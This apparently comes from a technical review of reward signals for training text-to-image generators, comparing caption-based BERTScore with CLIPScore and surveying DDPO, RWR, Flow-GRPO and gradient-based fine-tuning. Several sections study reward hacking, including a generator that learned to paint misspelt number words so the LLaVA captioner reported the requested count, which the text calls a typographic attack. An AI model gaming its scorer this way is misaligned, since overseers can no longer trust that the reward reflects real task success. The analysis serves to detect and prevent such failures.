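Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, used both recall and precision for a different purpose, to detect when a generator is uncertain about a prompt. They captioned the generated images and compared the captions with the prompts. They expected low recall to reveal concepts the generator had not learned, and low precision to reveal prompts so vague that the generator filled in the details itself. They tested four generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer SDXL and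 PixArt-Σ, and used the vision-language model Molmo to write the captions.

BERTScore recall was higher for an ordinary prompt than for one about a microscope image in 89% of random comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 74% for satellite images and 57% for textures. A version of ROUGE, a metric that counts exact word matches in order, reached 91%, 89% and 57% on the same three comparisons. BERTScore's soft matching brought no advantage on this task and did clearly worse on satellite images, possibly because it gives credit for related words. These results are weaker evidence about single images than they seem, because the groups of prompts also differed in wording, with GPT-4 writing the ordinary ones and a LLaVA model the unusual ones.

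Precision fared worse. For vague prompts of the form "An image of" plus an object, ROUGE precision was lower than for detailed prompts in practically every comparison. BERTScore precision was lower in only 59%, and in only 37% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it usually favoured the vague prompts. ROUGE precision falls on vague prompts because a caption of normal length must contain many words that are missing from a prompt of four or five. BERTScore gives each of those words partial credit. A developer who wanted to penalise extra objects, such as umbrellas and dogs, could therefore not rely on adding BERTScore precision to the reward. On prompts with spelling mistakes, BERTScore precision did better than ROUGE precision, at 74% against 35%.

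Using recall alone may let a generator raise its reward slightly by making busier pictures. A busier picture may lead the captioner to write a longer description, which gives each prompt word more candidates to match. For example, "riding" may match "driving" in "a man driving past" fairly well, even if the picture shows no one riding anything. This follows from the formula, but how much a generator could gain in practice would depend on how long the captioner's descriptions get.

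### Errors in the description

The captioner can leave out something that is in the picture. LLaVA is asked what is happening in the picture, which suits prompts such as "playing chess" and "washing dishes" but not "green kiwi" or "table under vase". For a picture of a kiwi, it might describe a piece of fruit on a table without mentioning the fruit's colour. A green kiwi and a brown one would then get the same reward. Hu and colleagues used prompts about colours and positions when they trained on CLIPScore, but they report training on BERTScore only for the animal prompts, so their results do not show whether this happens.

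Details that the captioner invents do more damage, because they can earn a reward for a failed picture. If the picture shows a dolphin lying against a bicycle, a captioner that has learned what usually happens near bicycles may write that the dolphin is riding it, and the reward would be the same as for a correct picture. Black and colleagues acknowledge that details count only as far as the vision-language model can make them out. Franchi and colleagues list the captioner's biases and inaccuracies among the limitations of their method. In the clearest case from training, which involved numbers of animals, the generator learned to draw misspelt number words that led LLaVA to report the right count.

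The two kinds of failure are easy to tell apart. If the captioner describes a dolphin as a "shark", the error is in the captioning. If the description correctly places the bike on top of the dolphin but the reward is still high, the error is in the text comparison. CLIPScore has no intermediate result that would allow this check. Saving the descriptions during training adds almost no overhead, and it would be sensible to regularly read a few dozen of the highest-scoring ones beside their pictures.

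### Errors in the comparison

Even with a perfect captioner, the reward would still have BERTScore's own errors. Zhang and colleagues looked for these by ranking 560 machine translations by human judgement and by BERTScore F1, with rank 1 for the translation closest to its reference. In one translation, a lack of English was an obstacle to finding work, but the reference had German. People ranked it 558th and BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation had Tuesday instead of Monday and was ranked 413th and 135th, again by people and by BERTScore. A third dropped "running" from "His car was still running in the driveway" and was ranked 299th and 49th.

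The last example is worrying because the reward should distinguish a dolphin riding a bike from a dolphin with a bike. These errors occur because the word that changes the sentence's meaning is only one term in an average, and its replacement usually has a similar vector. BERTScore also made the opposite mistake, ranking "about 1,80 metres" far from "about 5ft 11in", though the two heights are practically the same.

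*FinNuE* (2025), a study of financial text, traces BERTScore's insensitivity to numerical differences to two steps of the calculation. The language model's tokeniser splits 3.56 into separate pieces, so no vector represents the whole quantity. The matching step then pairs 4 with 40 because they share a digit, and the score stays high despite the tenfold difference. Image prompts more often contain phrases like "four dolphins" than figures like "4%". Number words avoid the splitting but can probably still be mismatched, since "four" and "six" occur in much the same contexts and should have similar vectors.

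**Negation.** *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews earlier work in which researchers altered sentences in various ways and recorded how several metrics, including BERTScore, responded. The scores fell for other alterations but stayed relatively high for negated sentences. The weakness may come from the underlying language model. In one of the reviewed studies, BERT filled in the same category word, such as "fish" for a trout, whether or not the sentence contained "not". *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translations of emotional text, similarly concluded that BERTScore does not adequately register when a word has turned into its opposite.

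Captions add another difficulty because people and captioners rarely mention what is absent. For the prompt "a street with no cars", the captioner might describe a correct image as "an empty street at dawn" and an incorrect one as "cars parked along a street". The incorrect image's caption closely matches both "street" and "cars", so its recall would probably be higher, and the generator would learn to add cars.

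**Swapped roles.** The sentences "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree" contain the same words, so only the effect of context on the words' vectors can lower the score. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this effect helps on PAWS, a collection that includes difficult pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A good metric should give true paraphrases higher scores than such pairs.

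BERTScore recall gave the true paraphrase the higher score in 68.5% of comparisons, compared with 74.4% on ordinary pairs of questions. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, fell from 70.7% to 52.7%, close to chance. Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign of BERTScore's robustness, and it is more robust than BLEU. As a reward, though, it would still be unreliable for distinguishing who is riding whom, because it gets about three comparisons in ten wrong. A BERT model fine-tuned on examples of this kind reached 83.1%, so BERT can evidently capture more of the structure than BERTScore retains by averaging the best matches.

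The matching step also allows several prompt words to match the same word in the description. If the prompt is "a red car and a red bus" and the description is "a red car and a blue bus", both occurrences of "red" in the prompt can match the single "red" in the description, so the bus's wrong colour lowers the score very little. A stricter method would assign each word its own share of the other text. Zhang and colleagues tried one such method on translations and found no consistent improvement, but the quality of a translation seldom depends on which of two objects is red.

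These studies covered translations, financial statements and questions. None measured how often the errors affect a reward for images, which will depend on the prompts. With "a(n) [animal] [activity]", role swaps and negations hardly arise, and the main risk is that an image of the wrong animal scores too high. Someone training on prompts that specify counts, positions or exclusions would run into the errors constantly.

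### Indistinguishable pictures with different scores

Hu and colleagues found another problem, with the reward as a whole. They built it from the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5 and a large relative of BERT called DeBERTa. To compare its stability with CLIPScore's, they generated 768 pairs of pictures. Each picture took 20 denoising steps, and the two in a pair shared all but the last. The files differed, but Hu and colleagues could not tell the paired pictures apart by eye, so a reliable reward should give both nearly the same score.

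For almost every pair of images that looked the same, the two CLIPScores differed by less than 0.01. Under the BERTScore reward, many pairs differed by more than that. Training raised the average BERTScore by only 0.01 to 0.03, so an invisible change to one image could shift its score by a large fraction of the gain from training. Hu and colleagues called differences of this size intolerable and recommended CLIPScore as the reward.

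Using the same threshold of 0.01 for both metrics is roughly fair here. Their training on CLIPScore with the method of Black and colleagues raised the cosine by about 0.018 on new animal prompts, so 0.01 is a substantial part of the gain for either reward.

The instability probably comes from the captioner's choice of words. If "bicycle" and "scooter" are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the pixels can switch the caption from one to the other and alter the rest of the sentence too, whereas CLIP's vector would shift only slightly. The short prompts make this worse. With five words in the prompt, a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 in the best match for one of them lowers the recall by 0.02, which is about the average gain from a whole run.

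Training can tolerate a fair amount of random error, as long as it does not favour any type of picture. Over thousands of pictures, descriptions that score too high and too low roughly cancel, though learning is slower. The size of the error matters relative to the ordinary spread of scores among pictures for the same prompt, because normalisation divides by that spread. An error of 0.01 is a minor problem if pictures of a dolphin on a bike typically differ by 0.05, but it makes the reward mostly noise if they differ by only 0.01. The test on near-identical pairs measures only the error, so it cannot show which case applies. The BERTScore did rise during training, which rules out a reward of pure noise.

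Averaging the scores of several descriptions of each picture would reduce the random part of the error. If the errors are independent, four descriptions halve the typical random error and sixteen cut it to a quarter. Averaging would not reduce systematic errors, such as a captioner describing every dolphin as a shark. The descriptions also have to vary. A captioner that always picks the most probable word produces the same sentence for the same picture, so it would have to be given slightly altered copies. Captioning is already the slow part of this reward, and the time would grow in proportion to the number of descriptions. Hu and colleagues do not report trying this.

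A newer captioner should make fewer of those systematic errors, which is a better reason to switch than stability. It is unclear whether it would also be steadier, since a more accurate model could still use either "bike" or "bicycle". Long, detailed captions could even make the scores of different pictures more alike, because more of the prompt's words would have close matches in every caption. Changing the captioner also would not stop BERTScore from treating "four" and "six" as nearly the same.

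However, the recommendation of CLIPScore rests only on its stability. A reward that gave every picture the same score would pass the 768-pair test perfectly. A stable CLIPScore can still give the wrong picture a higher score when the prompt depends on who does what to whom. Deciding between the two rewards would require training a generator on each and asking people which pictures match the prompts better. Hu and colleagues asked people only about models trained on CLIPScore.

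### Newer rewards that use a vision-language model

The BERTScore reward relies on a round trip from text to image and back to text. This is a form of cycle consistency, the idea that the result of a round trip should resemble the starting point. Two recent projects go from image to text and back to image instead. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) evaluates a caption by generating an image from it with a fixed model and comparing that image with the original. *CycleCap* (2026) uses a similar comparison as a reward to train the captioner, while the generator stays fixed. A detail that the caption omits is likely to be missing or wrong in the generated image, so the captioner learns to include it. Using a more thorough captioner like this could indirectly improve the BERTScore reward, without changing how the texts are compared.

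*PromptEcho* (2026) removes that comparison. It shows a vision-language model the generated picture with the request "Describe this image in detail." The model does not write a description. The program feeds it the original prompt as if it were the answer and records how probable the model finds each token. The reward is

$$R = -\text{CE}(c \mid x, q)$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x$ the picture, $q$ the request, and CE the cross-entropy, which is low when the prompt's tokens are probable. Suppose the program has fed in "a dolphin riding a". With a correct picture, the model might give "bike" a probability of 0.5, and with a dolphin in the sea 0.01. The logarithms are −0.7 and −4.6, so the missing bicycle costs a great deal.

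This design avoids several of the difficulties above. The program reads the model's probabilities directly instead of making it choose between "bike" and "scooter", which ought to make the reward steadier. A detail in the prompt counts even if the model would not have mentioned it. Word order counts too, since the model predicts each token from the ones before it. But a vision-language model that cannot tell whether the dolphin is on the bicycle or beside it will give the prompt the same probability in both cases. *PromptEcho* also takes its training prompts from captions that the same model wrote for existing images. The probabilities may be less informative for a short prompt in a user's own style, because such a prompt is an unlikely answer to a request for a detailed description, whatever the picture shows.

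*CapRL++* (2026) takes up an idea that Black and colleagues had left for later, letting a language model write questions to suit each prompt. Most of the project concerns captioners, which earn a reward when a language model correctly answers questions about an image from the caption alone. In the variant for image generators, a program prepares multiple-choice questions from each prompt before training. During training, a vision-language model answers them from the generated picture, and the reward is the share of correct answers. This training improved how well the generator followed prompts.

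For our running prompt, one question might be "Where is the dolphin?", with "on the bike", "beside the bike" and "in the sea" among the answers. A wrong relation then loses the whole point for that question, whereas BERTScore would have deducted a few hundredths. The same goes for showing four animals instead of six. The vision-language model can still misread the picture, and anything that no question covers goes unrewarded, like the beach and the dogs under recall. The reward is also coarse, since five questions allow only six different values. When all the pictures for a prompt get the same number right, the reward gives the generator no information about which was better.

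## Training on the score, and how many queries it takes

CLIPScore and the BERTScore reward each give a finished picture a single number. The generator runs its network 50 times to make that picture, and the number does not show which steps helped. Black and colleagues address this with an algorithm called denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). Hu and colleagues built their own variant of it, and newer methods keep its main ideas.

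### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning deals with a program that repeatedly finds itself in some state, chooses an action and at some point receives a reward. The rule for choosing actions is called the policy. Black and colleagues describe denoising in these terms:

- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy array $x_t$.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner array $x_{t-1}$, which becomes part of the next state.
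- The policy is $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$, the probability distribution from which the program draws that array, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.
- The reward is zero until the last step, when it is the score $r(x_0, c)$ of the finished picture.

Splitting the process into steps makes the mathematics manageable. It is not feasible to compute exactly how likely a generator is to produce a given picture, because countless paths of noisy arrays could lead to it. A single step is simple, though, since it is just the network's estimate plus random noise of a known size. The logarithm of its probability is

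$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Training should increase the average reward, $J(\theta)$. The weights affect this average only by making some paths more probable than others. The gradient of any probability $p$ equals $p \, \nabla \log p$, so the gradient of the average reward is itself an average, which the program can estimate from the pictures it has generated:

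$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right]$$

The sum appears because the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. This gradient is called the score-function gradient, or REINFORCE, and the first version of DDPO uses it directly.

For example, if the network's estimate for one coordinate of the array is 0.40 and the program draws noise of +0.12, the next value is 0.52. The update then moves the estimate up towards 0.52 if the picture earns a positive reward, and down if the reward is negative. Most of these random draws had nothing to do with the score, so one picture provides very little information. It takes thousands of pictures for the accidental changes to cancel out and leave the useful ones, which is a large part of why DDPO needs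 so many reward queries.

The reward appears in the formula only as a multiplier, so training can use any score without computing its derivative. For example, Black and colleagues trained generators to produce images whose JPEG files were as small or as large as possible.

The same multiplier applies to all the steps, whether or not they contributed to the result. Hu and colleagues measured how much this matters with groups of three pictures that shared the first part of a 20-step process. Groups contained both well-matched and badly matched pictures 66.4% of the time when they shared only the initial noise, 28.9% when they shared the first ten steps, and 8.2% when they shared the first 18. The early steps evidently determine much of the outcome, but later steps can still change how well a picture matches, and DDPO then reinforces or discourages the early steps for something they did not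 cause. Hu and colleagues' variant therefore starts by training only the last 14 steps and gradually adds the earlier ones.

### Several updates from one batch

The gradient formula holds only for pictures that the current network produced. After one update the network has changed, so the program must discard its batch of 256 pictures and generate new ones. The second version of DDPO corrects for the change by multiplying each step's contribution by the ratio

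$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the weights that generated the picture. If the updated network is twice as likely to take a certain step, that step counts double. This technique is called importance sampling. It allowed Black and colleagues to split each batch into four parts of 64 pictures and make an update with each.

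The correction becomes inaccurate when the two networks differ too much. DDPO limits the difference with clipping, which it takes from a standard reinforcement-learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each step, the program maximises

$$\min\left( \rho_t \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, \hat{A} \right)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is a normalised version of the reward and the clip function confines the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Black and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, which is very small by the standards of reinforcement learning. When $\hat{A}$ is positive, there is nothing more to gain from a step once its probability has risen by 0.01%. With the same number of queries, this version slightly outperformed the simpler one, probably because it makes more updates.

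Mixing predictions made with and without the prompt complicates training. Black and colleagues found that performance deteriorated rapidly after the first round if they trained only the prediction made with the prompt. They suspect that the mixing weight of 5 no longer suited the changed network, so each round started from worse pictures. Training the combined prediction instead solved the problem.

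### Reward-weighted regression

A simpler approach, reward-weighted regression (RWR), keeps the original training loss and uses the reward to decide how much each picture counts. The program generates pictures, scores them, adds noise to them as if they came from the original training collection, and minimises

$$w(x_0, c)\, \lVert \tilde{\mu}(x_0, t) - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert^2$$

Black and colleagues tried two kinds of weight. One is proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight grows with it. The other is 1 for the highest-reward tenth of the pictures for each prompt and 0 for the rest.

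In theory, RWR's weighting by $e^{\beta r}$ approximately maximises the reward if the loss is the exact logarithm of a picture's probability, but the denoising loss is only a bound on it. DDPO avoids this problem by using the exact probabilities of the denoising steps. RWR also never gives a picture a negative weight, so it can give little weight to a low-scoring picture, such as a dolphin lying beside a bike, but it can't push the network away from making such pictures, as DDPO can.

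DDPO reached higher rewards than both kinds of RWR on file size and aesthetic quality. However, RWR generated 10,000 pictures per round and DDPO 256, so after 50,000 queries RWR had completed five rounds and DDPO about 195. Black and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference by giving RWR smaller rounds. This raised RWR's rewards up to a point and then lowered them, and they never reached DDPO's. They did not try RWR on the BERTScore reward.

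### Normalised rewards and amplified noise

Suppose three pictures for "a dolphin riding a bike" have BERTScores of 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. Using these scores directly as multipliers would make all three pictures more likely, the best one only about 3% more strongly than the worst. The part the scores have in common would cancel out over a very large number of pictures, but in a batch of 256 it would mostly add noise.

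Black and colleagues therefore keep a running mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$ of the scores for each prompt, and train on

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - m_c}{s_c}$$

The mean of these three scores alone is 0.72 and their standard deviation is about 0.0082, so normalising them gives −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Training now makes the best picture more likely and the worst less likely. Because the mean and standard deviation are calculated separately for each prompt, a prompt that always scores high isn't treated as a success every time.

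Scores of 0.52, 0.72 and 0.92 would also become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, because normalisation removes the size of the differences and keeps only their proportions. This is necessary with CLIPScore, since important differences between pictures can amount to a few hundredths. But accidental differences produce an equally strong training signal. Many of the near-identical pictures in Hu and colleagues' 768 pairs differed by more than 0.01 under the BERTScore reward, so three equally good pictures could easily score 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. The update would then favour whichever picture the captioner happened to describe in words closest to the prompt.

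How often this happens depends on which pictures the program uses to calculate the statistics. In Black and colleagues' experiment, a batch of 256 pictures contained about two for each of the 135 prompts, too few to estimate a spread, so they also used earlier batches. If the recent pictures for the dolphin prompt had a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the three scores would become 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The accidental differences would remain but be much smaller.

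Hu and colleagues include only pictures from the past eight rounds, because scores change as the generator improves. Their formula divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. This is presumably a slip, but implementing it literally would turn the three scores into −150, 0 and +150.

### Groups of pictures on newer generators

Newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev use flow matching. The network learns a velocity $v$ that points from the picture towards the noise, and the program generates a picture by following it backwards. Only the initial noise is random. The later steps have no probabilities that DDPO could raise or lower, so Flow-GRPO adds noise to every step:

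$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \left( v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\bigl(x_t + (1-t)v\bigr) \right)\Delta t + \sigma_t \sqrt{|\Delta t|}\; \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the fresh noise, $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the picture), and the term with $\sigma_t^2$ compensates for the added noise, so that in theory the finished pictures have the same distribution as before. Training is then much as in DDPO, with ratios and clipping. The main difference is that Flow-GRPO generates a group of pictures for one prompt and normalises their rewards using the mean and standard deviation of that group alone.

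Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that reward hacking arises when the pictures in a group score almost the same. The gradient contains a factor of $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, so when $\sigma_r$ is tiny, small errors in the scorer become large training signals. They call this an "illusory advantage". Their set-up makes close scores likely, because the eight pictures in each group start from the same initial noise and differ only through the noise added later.

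Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and a picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The researchers say this helps because win rates are more spread out than scores. That explanation is incomplete, because their method also normalises the win rates, which removes the extra spread. If the comparisons followed the scores, pictures scoring 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 would have win rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, but both sets of numbers normalise to −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

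Win rates limit the influence of a single outlier. If seven pictures in a group of eight score the same and one scores higher, however slightly, the higher one's normalised score is 2.65. With win rates and no ties, the best picture's normalised score is at most 1.53. This may partly explain why the method works. In a controlled test, Wang and colleagues kept the scores of UnifiedReward, another scorer of picture quality, but converted them into win rates. The pictures drifted much less towards an unnaturally dark style than in training on the raw scores, and the result on their own prompt-following benchmark rose from 63.62 to 64.32. Using the dedicated comparison model raised it to 69.46, so much of the total gain came from replacing UnifiedReward with a better model.

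Some of their runs on FLUX.1-dev included a CLIP reward. They trained with Flow-GRPO on HPSv2, a scorer of human preference, and on the sum of HPSv2 and CLIP. On GenEval, the percentages were:

| Training reward | Overall | Counting | Position | Attributes on the right object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.92 | 71.56 | 18.50 | 42.25 |
| HPSv2 | 59.31 | 62.81 | 21.00 | 34.75 |
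| HPSv2 + CLIP | 64.85 | 71.81 | 19.00 | 40.75 |

Adding CLIP reversed the drop in counting that HPSv2 had caused and raised the overall result slightly above the original model's. Scores for position and attributes, the two categories that depend most on the structure CLIP's vectors tend to lose, improved little or not at all over the original. Adding a CLIP reward to the win-rate method raised the overall GenEval result from 70.53 to 71.26, while all four measures of picture quality fell slightly.

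### Gradients through the reward

All the methods so far treat the reward as a black box, since they use the score but not how it came about. CLIPScore, however, comes from a neural network, and a program can calculate how a small change in any pixel would change the score. It can then trace that change back through the denoising steps to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta r = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0} \cdot \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}$$

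Methods such as DRaFT, AlignProp and ReFL fine-tune diffusion models by back-propagating through the reward. This extracts far more information from each picture than DDPO does. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the gradient contains a number for each of the 786,432 colour values, while DDPO uses one number for the whole picture.

The BERTScore reward in its ordinary form provides no useful gradient with respect to the image, because the captioner has to choose words. A slight change in a pixel usually leaves the caption and score unchanged, but occasionally it switches a word and the score jumps. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, even though BERTScore itself is built from a neural network. A reward like that of *PromptEcho*, which uses the probability of the prompt's words without generating a caption, would avoid this problem in principle.

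Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, call tracing the gradient through many denoising steps impractical because the gradients become unstable. In one of their tests, estimating the finished picture in two steps worked better than in one, but training was unstable with four.

They also compared gradient-based methods with DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but their images matched the prompts much less well according to two other scorers. DDPO did not reach a comparable aesthetic score. The aesthetic predictor applies a simple formula to CLIP's image vector, so the gradient passes through the same kind of encoder as with CLIPScore. But the predictor, unlike CLIPScore, doesn't take the prompt as input. It doesn't penalise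 a generator for replacing the prompt's dolphin with a sunset that scores higher, so the loss of prompt match might be smaller with CLIPScore.

Universal guidance follows the reward's gradient while generating each picture, without fine-tuning the network. When Black and colleagues tested it on the prompt "wolf", it raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO reached 6.63 after 20,000 queries. Universal guidance took almost two minutes per picture on an A100 graphics card, compared with four seconds for a fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning soon saves time for anyone who needs many pictures.

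### Learning a substitute for the reward

If each query is expensive, for instance because it requires a human rating, a developer can train a substitute network to predict the reward and use that network's gradients. SEIKO, a 2024 method, does this by alternating between querying the true scorer on new pictures, updating the substitute and fine-tuning the generator on the substitute. It adds a bonus for pictures whose predicted reward is uncertain, so that the limited queries go to the most informative ones.

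Kang and colleagues' method, SQDF, uses a substitute as well but shortens the path that the gradient has to travel. The program takes a noisy array from a store of earlier runs and denoises it by one step. A consistency model, which is a network trained to jump from a noisy array straight to a clean picture, then predicts the result. The substitute scores the prediction, and the gradient passes back through the consistency model and the single denoising step. The loss is

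$$-\gamma^{t-1}\, r\bigl(f(x_{t-1})\bigr) + \alpha \, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $f$ is the consistency model, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a KL penalty for moving away from the original generator, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that reduces the influence of the early steps, where the predictions are least accurate.

Both methods and a version of PPO with a KL penalty had the same query budget in Kang and colleagues' comparison. The target was again the aesthetic score, and ImageReward, a scorer trained on human preferences, served as a held-out metric for prompt match:

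| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 |
| SEIKO, first variant | 7.80 | −1.69 |
| SEIKO, second variant | 7.49 | −1.08 |
| SQDF, first variant | 7.87 | 1.14 |
| SQDF, second variant | 7.87 | 1.10 |

The variants differ in how they estimate uncertainty. Four of the five runs used a differentiable substitute, and all four gained more on the target than PPO did. SQDF's pictures matched their prompts well, but SEIKO's matched theirs about as badly as PPO's did.

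A substitute network would also provide gradients for the BERTScore reward, since it could learn to predict the score from the picture without writing a caption. Kang and colleagues did not test this. The generator could exploit the substitute's errors as well as those of the captioner and the text comparison. SQDF's reduced weight on early steps might suit aesthetic scores better than prompt match, given how much the first ten steps decided in Hu and colleagues' test.

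### Query counts and compute times

Black and colleagues plot their results against the number of reward queries because evaluating the reward is often the limiting factor in practice. The reported budgets are:

| Run | Generator | Reward | Queries | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, DDPO | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Several, including the BERTScore reward | 50,000 | TPU v4-64 pod, about 4 hours; LLaVA on 8 separate A100 cards |
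| Black and colleagues, RWR | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | File size, aesthetic score | 50,000 | TPU v3-128 pod, about 4 hours |
| Hu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIPScore | 25,600 | 8 RTX 3090 cards, about 36 hours |
| Hu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | BERTScore reward | 25,600 | 8 RTX 3090 cards, about 80 hours |
| Wang and colleagues, timing test | FLUX.1-dev | UnifiedReward | 32 per training step | 4 H800 cards, plus 4 for the reward; 3 seconds of scoring per step |
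| Wang and colleagues, timing test | FLUX.1-dev | Win rates | 112 comparisons per training step | Same cards; 7 seconds of scoring per step |

A TPU pod is a cluster of Google's chips for neural networks, and the RTX 3090 is a consumer graphics card. Black and colleagues' cluster processed about 3.5 pictures per second. When training on CLIPScore, Hu and colleagues' eight cards processed about one every five seconds, even though they used 20 denoising steps per picture instead of 50. The times therefore reflect the hardware at least as much as the algorithm. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on 64 H20 cards, so the timing test understates the computing power their training needs.

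The 36 hours probably refer to Hu and colleagues' own variant. They report that 50 rounds of training took about 36 hours with it and about 60 with DDPO. Their variant is faster because it trains only the later denoising steps for much of the run.

The two times that Hu and colleagues report also suggest how long the captioner takes. The BERTScore reward added 44 hours, or about six seconds per picture, if both times refer to the same training method. CLIPScore takes much less time to compute. The original metric processed 4,000 pairs per minute on one consumer card, and at that rate 25,600 queries would take less than seven minutes. Hu and colleagues used a larger and slower encoder, but most of their 36 hours must still have gone into generating pictures and updating the network. The number of queries is therefore a reasonable measure of computing time for the BERTScore reward but a poor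 one for CLIPScore.

Query counts are hard to compare across methods because a query does not always provide the same thing. DDPO gets one number from each query, while back-propagation gets a gradient. The win-rate method needs 112 comparisons to judge 32 pictures, and with groups of 16 it needs 480 comparisons for 64 pictures. SEIKO and SQDF count only queries to the true scorer and do not limit queries to the substitute. Hu and colleagues' variant scores three pictures that branch off from a shared beginning and trains on at most two of them, so at least a third of its queries do not lead directly to an update.

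The number of prompts also matters, because the queries are divided among them. Black and colleagues' 50,000 queries come to about 370 for each of their 135 animal prompts. Hu and colleagues trained on 45 of these prompts, one for each animal, so their smaller budget provided about 570 queries per prompt. Training on one prompt can also improve results on others, since they share one network. Black and colleagues credit this transfer for the progress on "a dolphin riding a bike", and their generator also improved on animals, objects and activities that were not in the training prompts, such as taking an exam. A developer with a limited budget may therefore get better results by including related prompts that already work some of the time than by spending every query on one that always fails.

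### Larger budgets and reward hacking

More queries give the generator more chances to find the scorer's errors. Black and colleagues saw early signs of this when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four prompts: "a green colored rabbit", "four wolves in the park", "a dog and a cat" and "a dog on the moon". They used ImageReward as the reward and the aesthetic score as a held-out metric. For the wolves prompt, the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 queries while training continued to optimise ImageReward. They call this overoptimisation significant but not severe or unreasonably fast, and the model still produced high-quality pictures at 20,000 queries.

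This result does not establish a limit of 25,000 queries for CLIPScore or the BERTScore reward. The reward was different, and the decline affected only one of the four prompts. The aesthetic score also doesn't measure whether there are four wolves, so its fall is evidence that the pictures looked worse, not that the count was wrong. With only four prompts, 25,000 queries is 6,250 per prompt, about 17 times the number per prompt in the 50,000-query run on animals.

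The reward affects how soon the decline begins. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the scores kept rising, but the pictures became severely oversaturated from around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the decline came later. They attribute this to HPSv2's scores being closer together within each group, so that normalisation amplifies the differences more. The result fits their theory, but the two scorers differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

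The training method matters too. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, SEIKO and SQDF had the same budget and similar aesthetic scores, but SEIKO's first variant ended at −1.69 on ImageReward and SQDF's at 1.14. A small budget therefore doesn't stop an efficient method from exploiting the scorer's errors, because a generator that learns more from each query can also reach those errors sooner. Tracking a held-out metric as the reward rises is more informative than counting queries.

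For CLIPScore, the best evidence comes from Hu and colleagues' run of 25,600 queries. People still preferred the pictures from their variant to those from the original model, so training had not yet made prompt match worse overall. Testing whether it eventually would requires continuing the same run to several times as many queries and asking people to judge pictures from each stage.

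## Text written into the image

Black and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion on prompts of the form "n animals", again using LLaVA to score the pictures. The generator began to add lettering that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One example has "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA read the lettering as the requested number, so a picture with the wrong count earned a high reward.

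This is a typographic attack, in which written words make a vision model misread an image. Usually a person adds the words deliberately, but here the generator learned to produce them during training. Black and colleagues present the turtles as an example and don't report what share of pictures contained lettering or how many queries passed before it appeared, so the example shows that training can lead to this result, but not how often it does.

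### How lettering raises the reward

Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and the captioner rarely counts animals. The recall, which averages the best match for each prompt word, might come out as follows (the descriptions and numbers are invented):

| Picture | Description | six | turtles | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six turtles, no lettering | "a group of turtles swimming" | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
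| Eight turtles, no lettering | "a group of turtles swimming" | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Eight turtles with lettering | "six turtles swimming" | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Eight turtles with lettering | "turtles under the words 'six turtles'" | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

When the image contains no text, the correct picture scores no higher than the wrong one, because the description contains no number. Writing "six" in the image adds that word to the description, where it matches the "six" in the prompt.

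The last description accurately reports the writing as writing and still scores 0.95. A captioner that always distinguished lettering from the rest of the scene could therefore still reward images containing it, as long as the captions included what was written.

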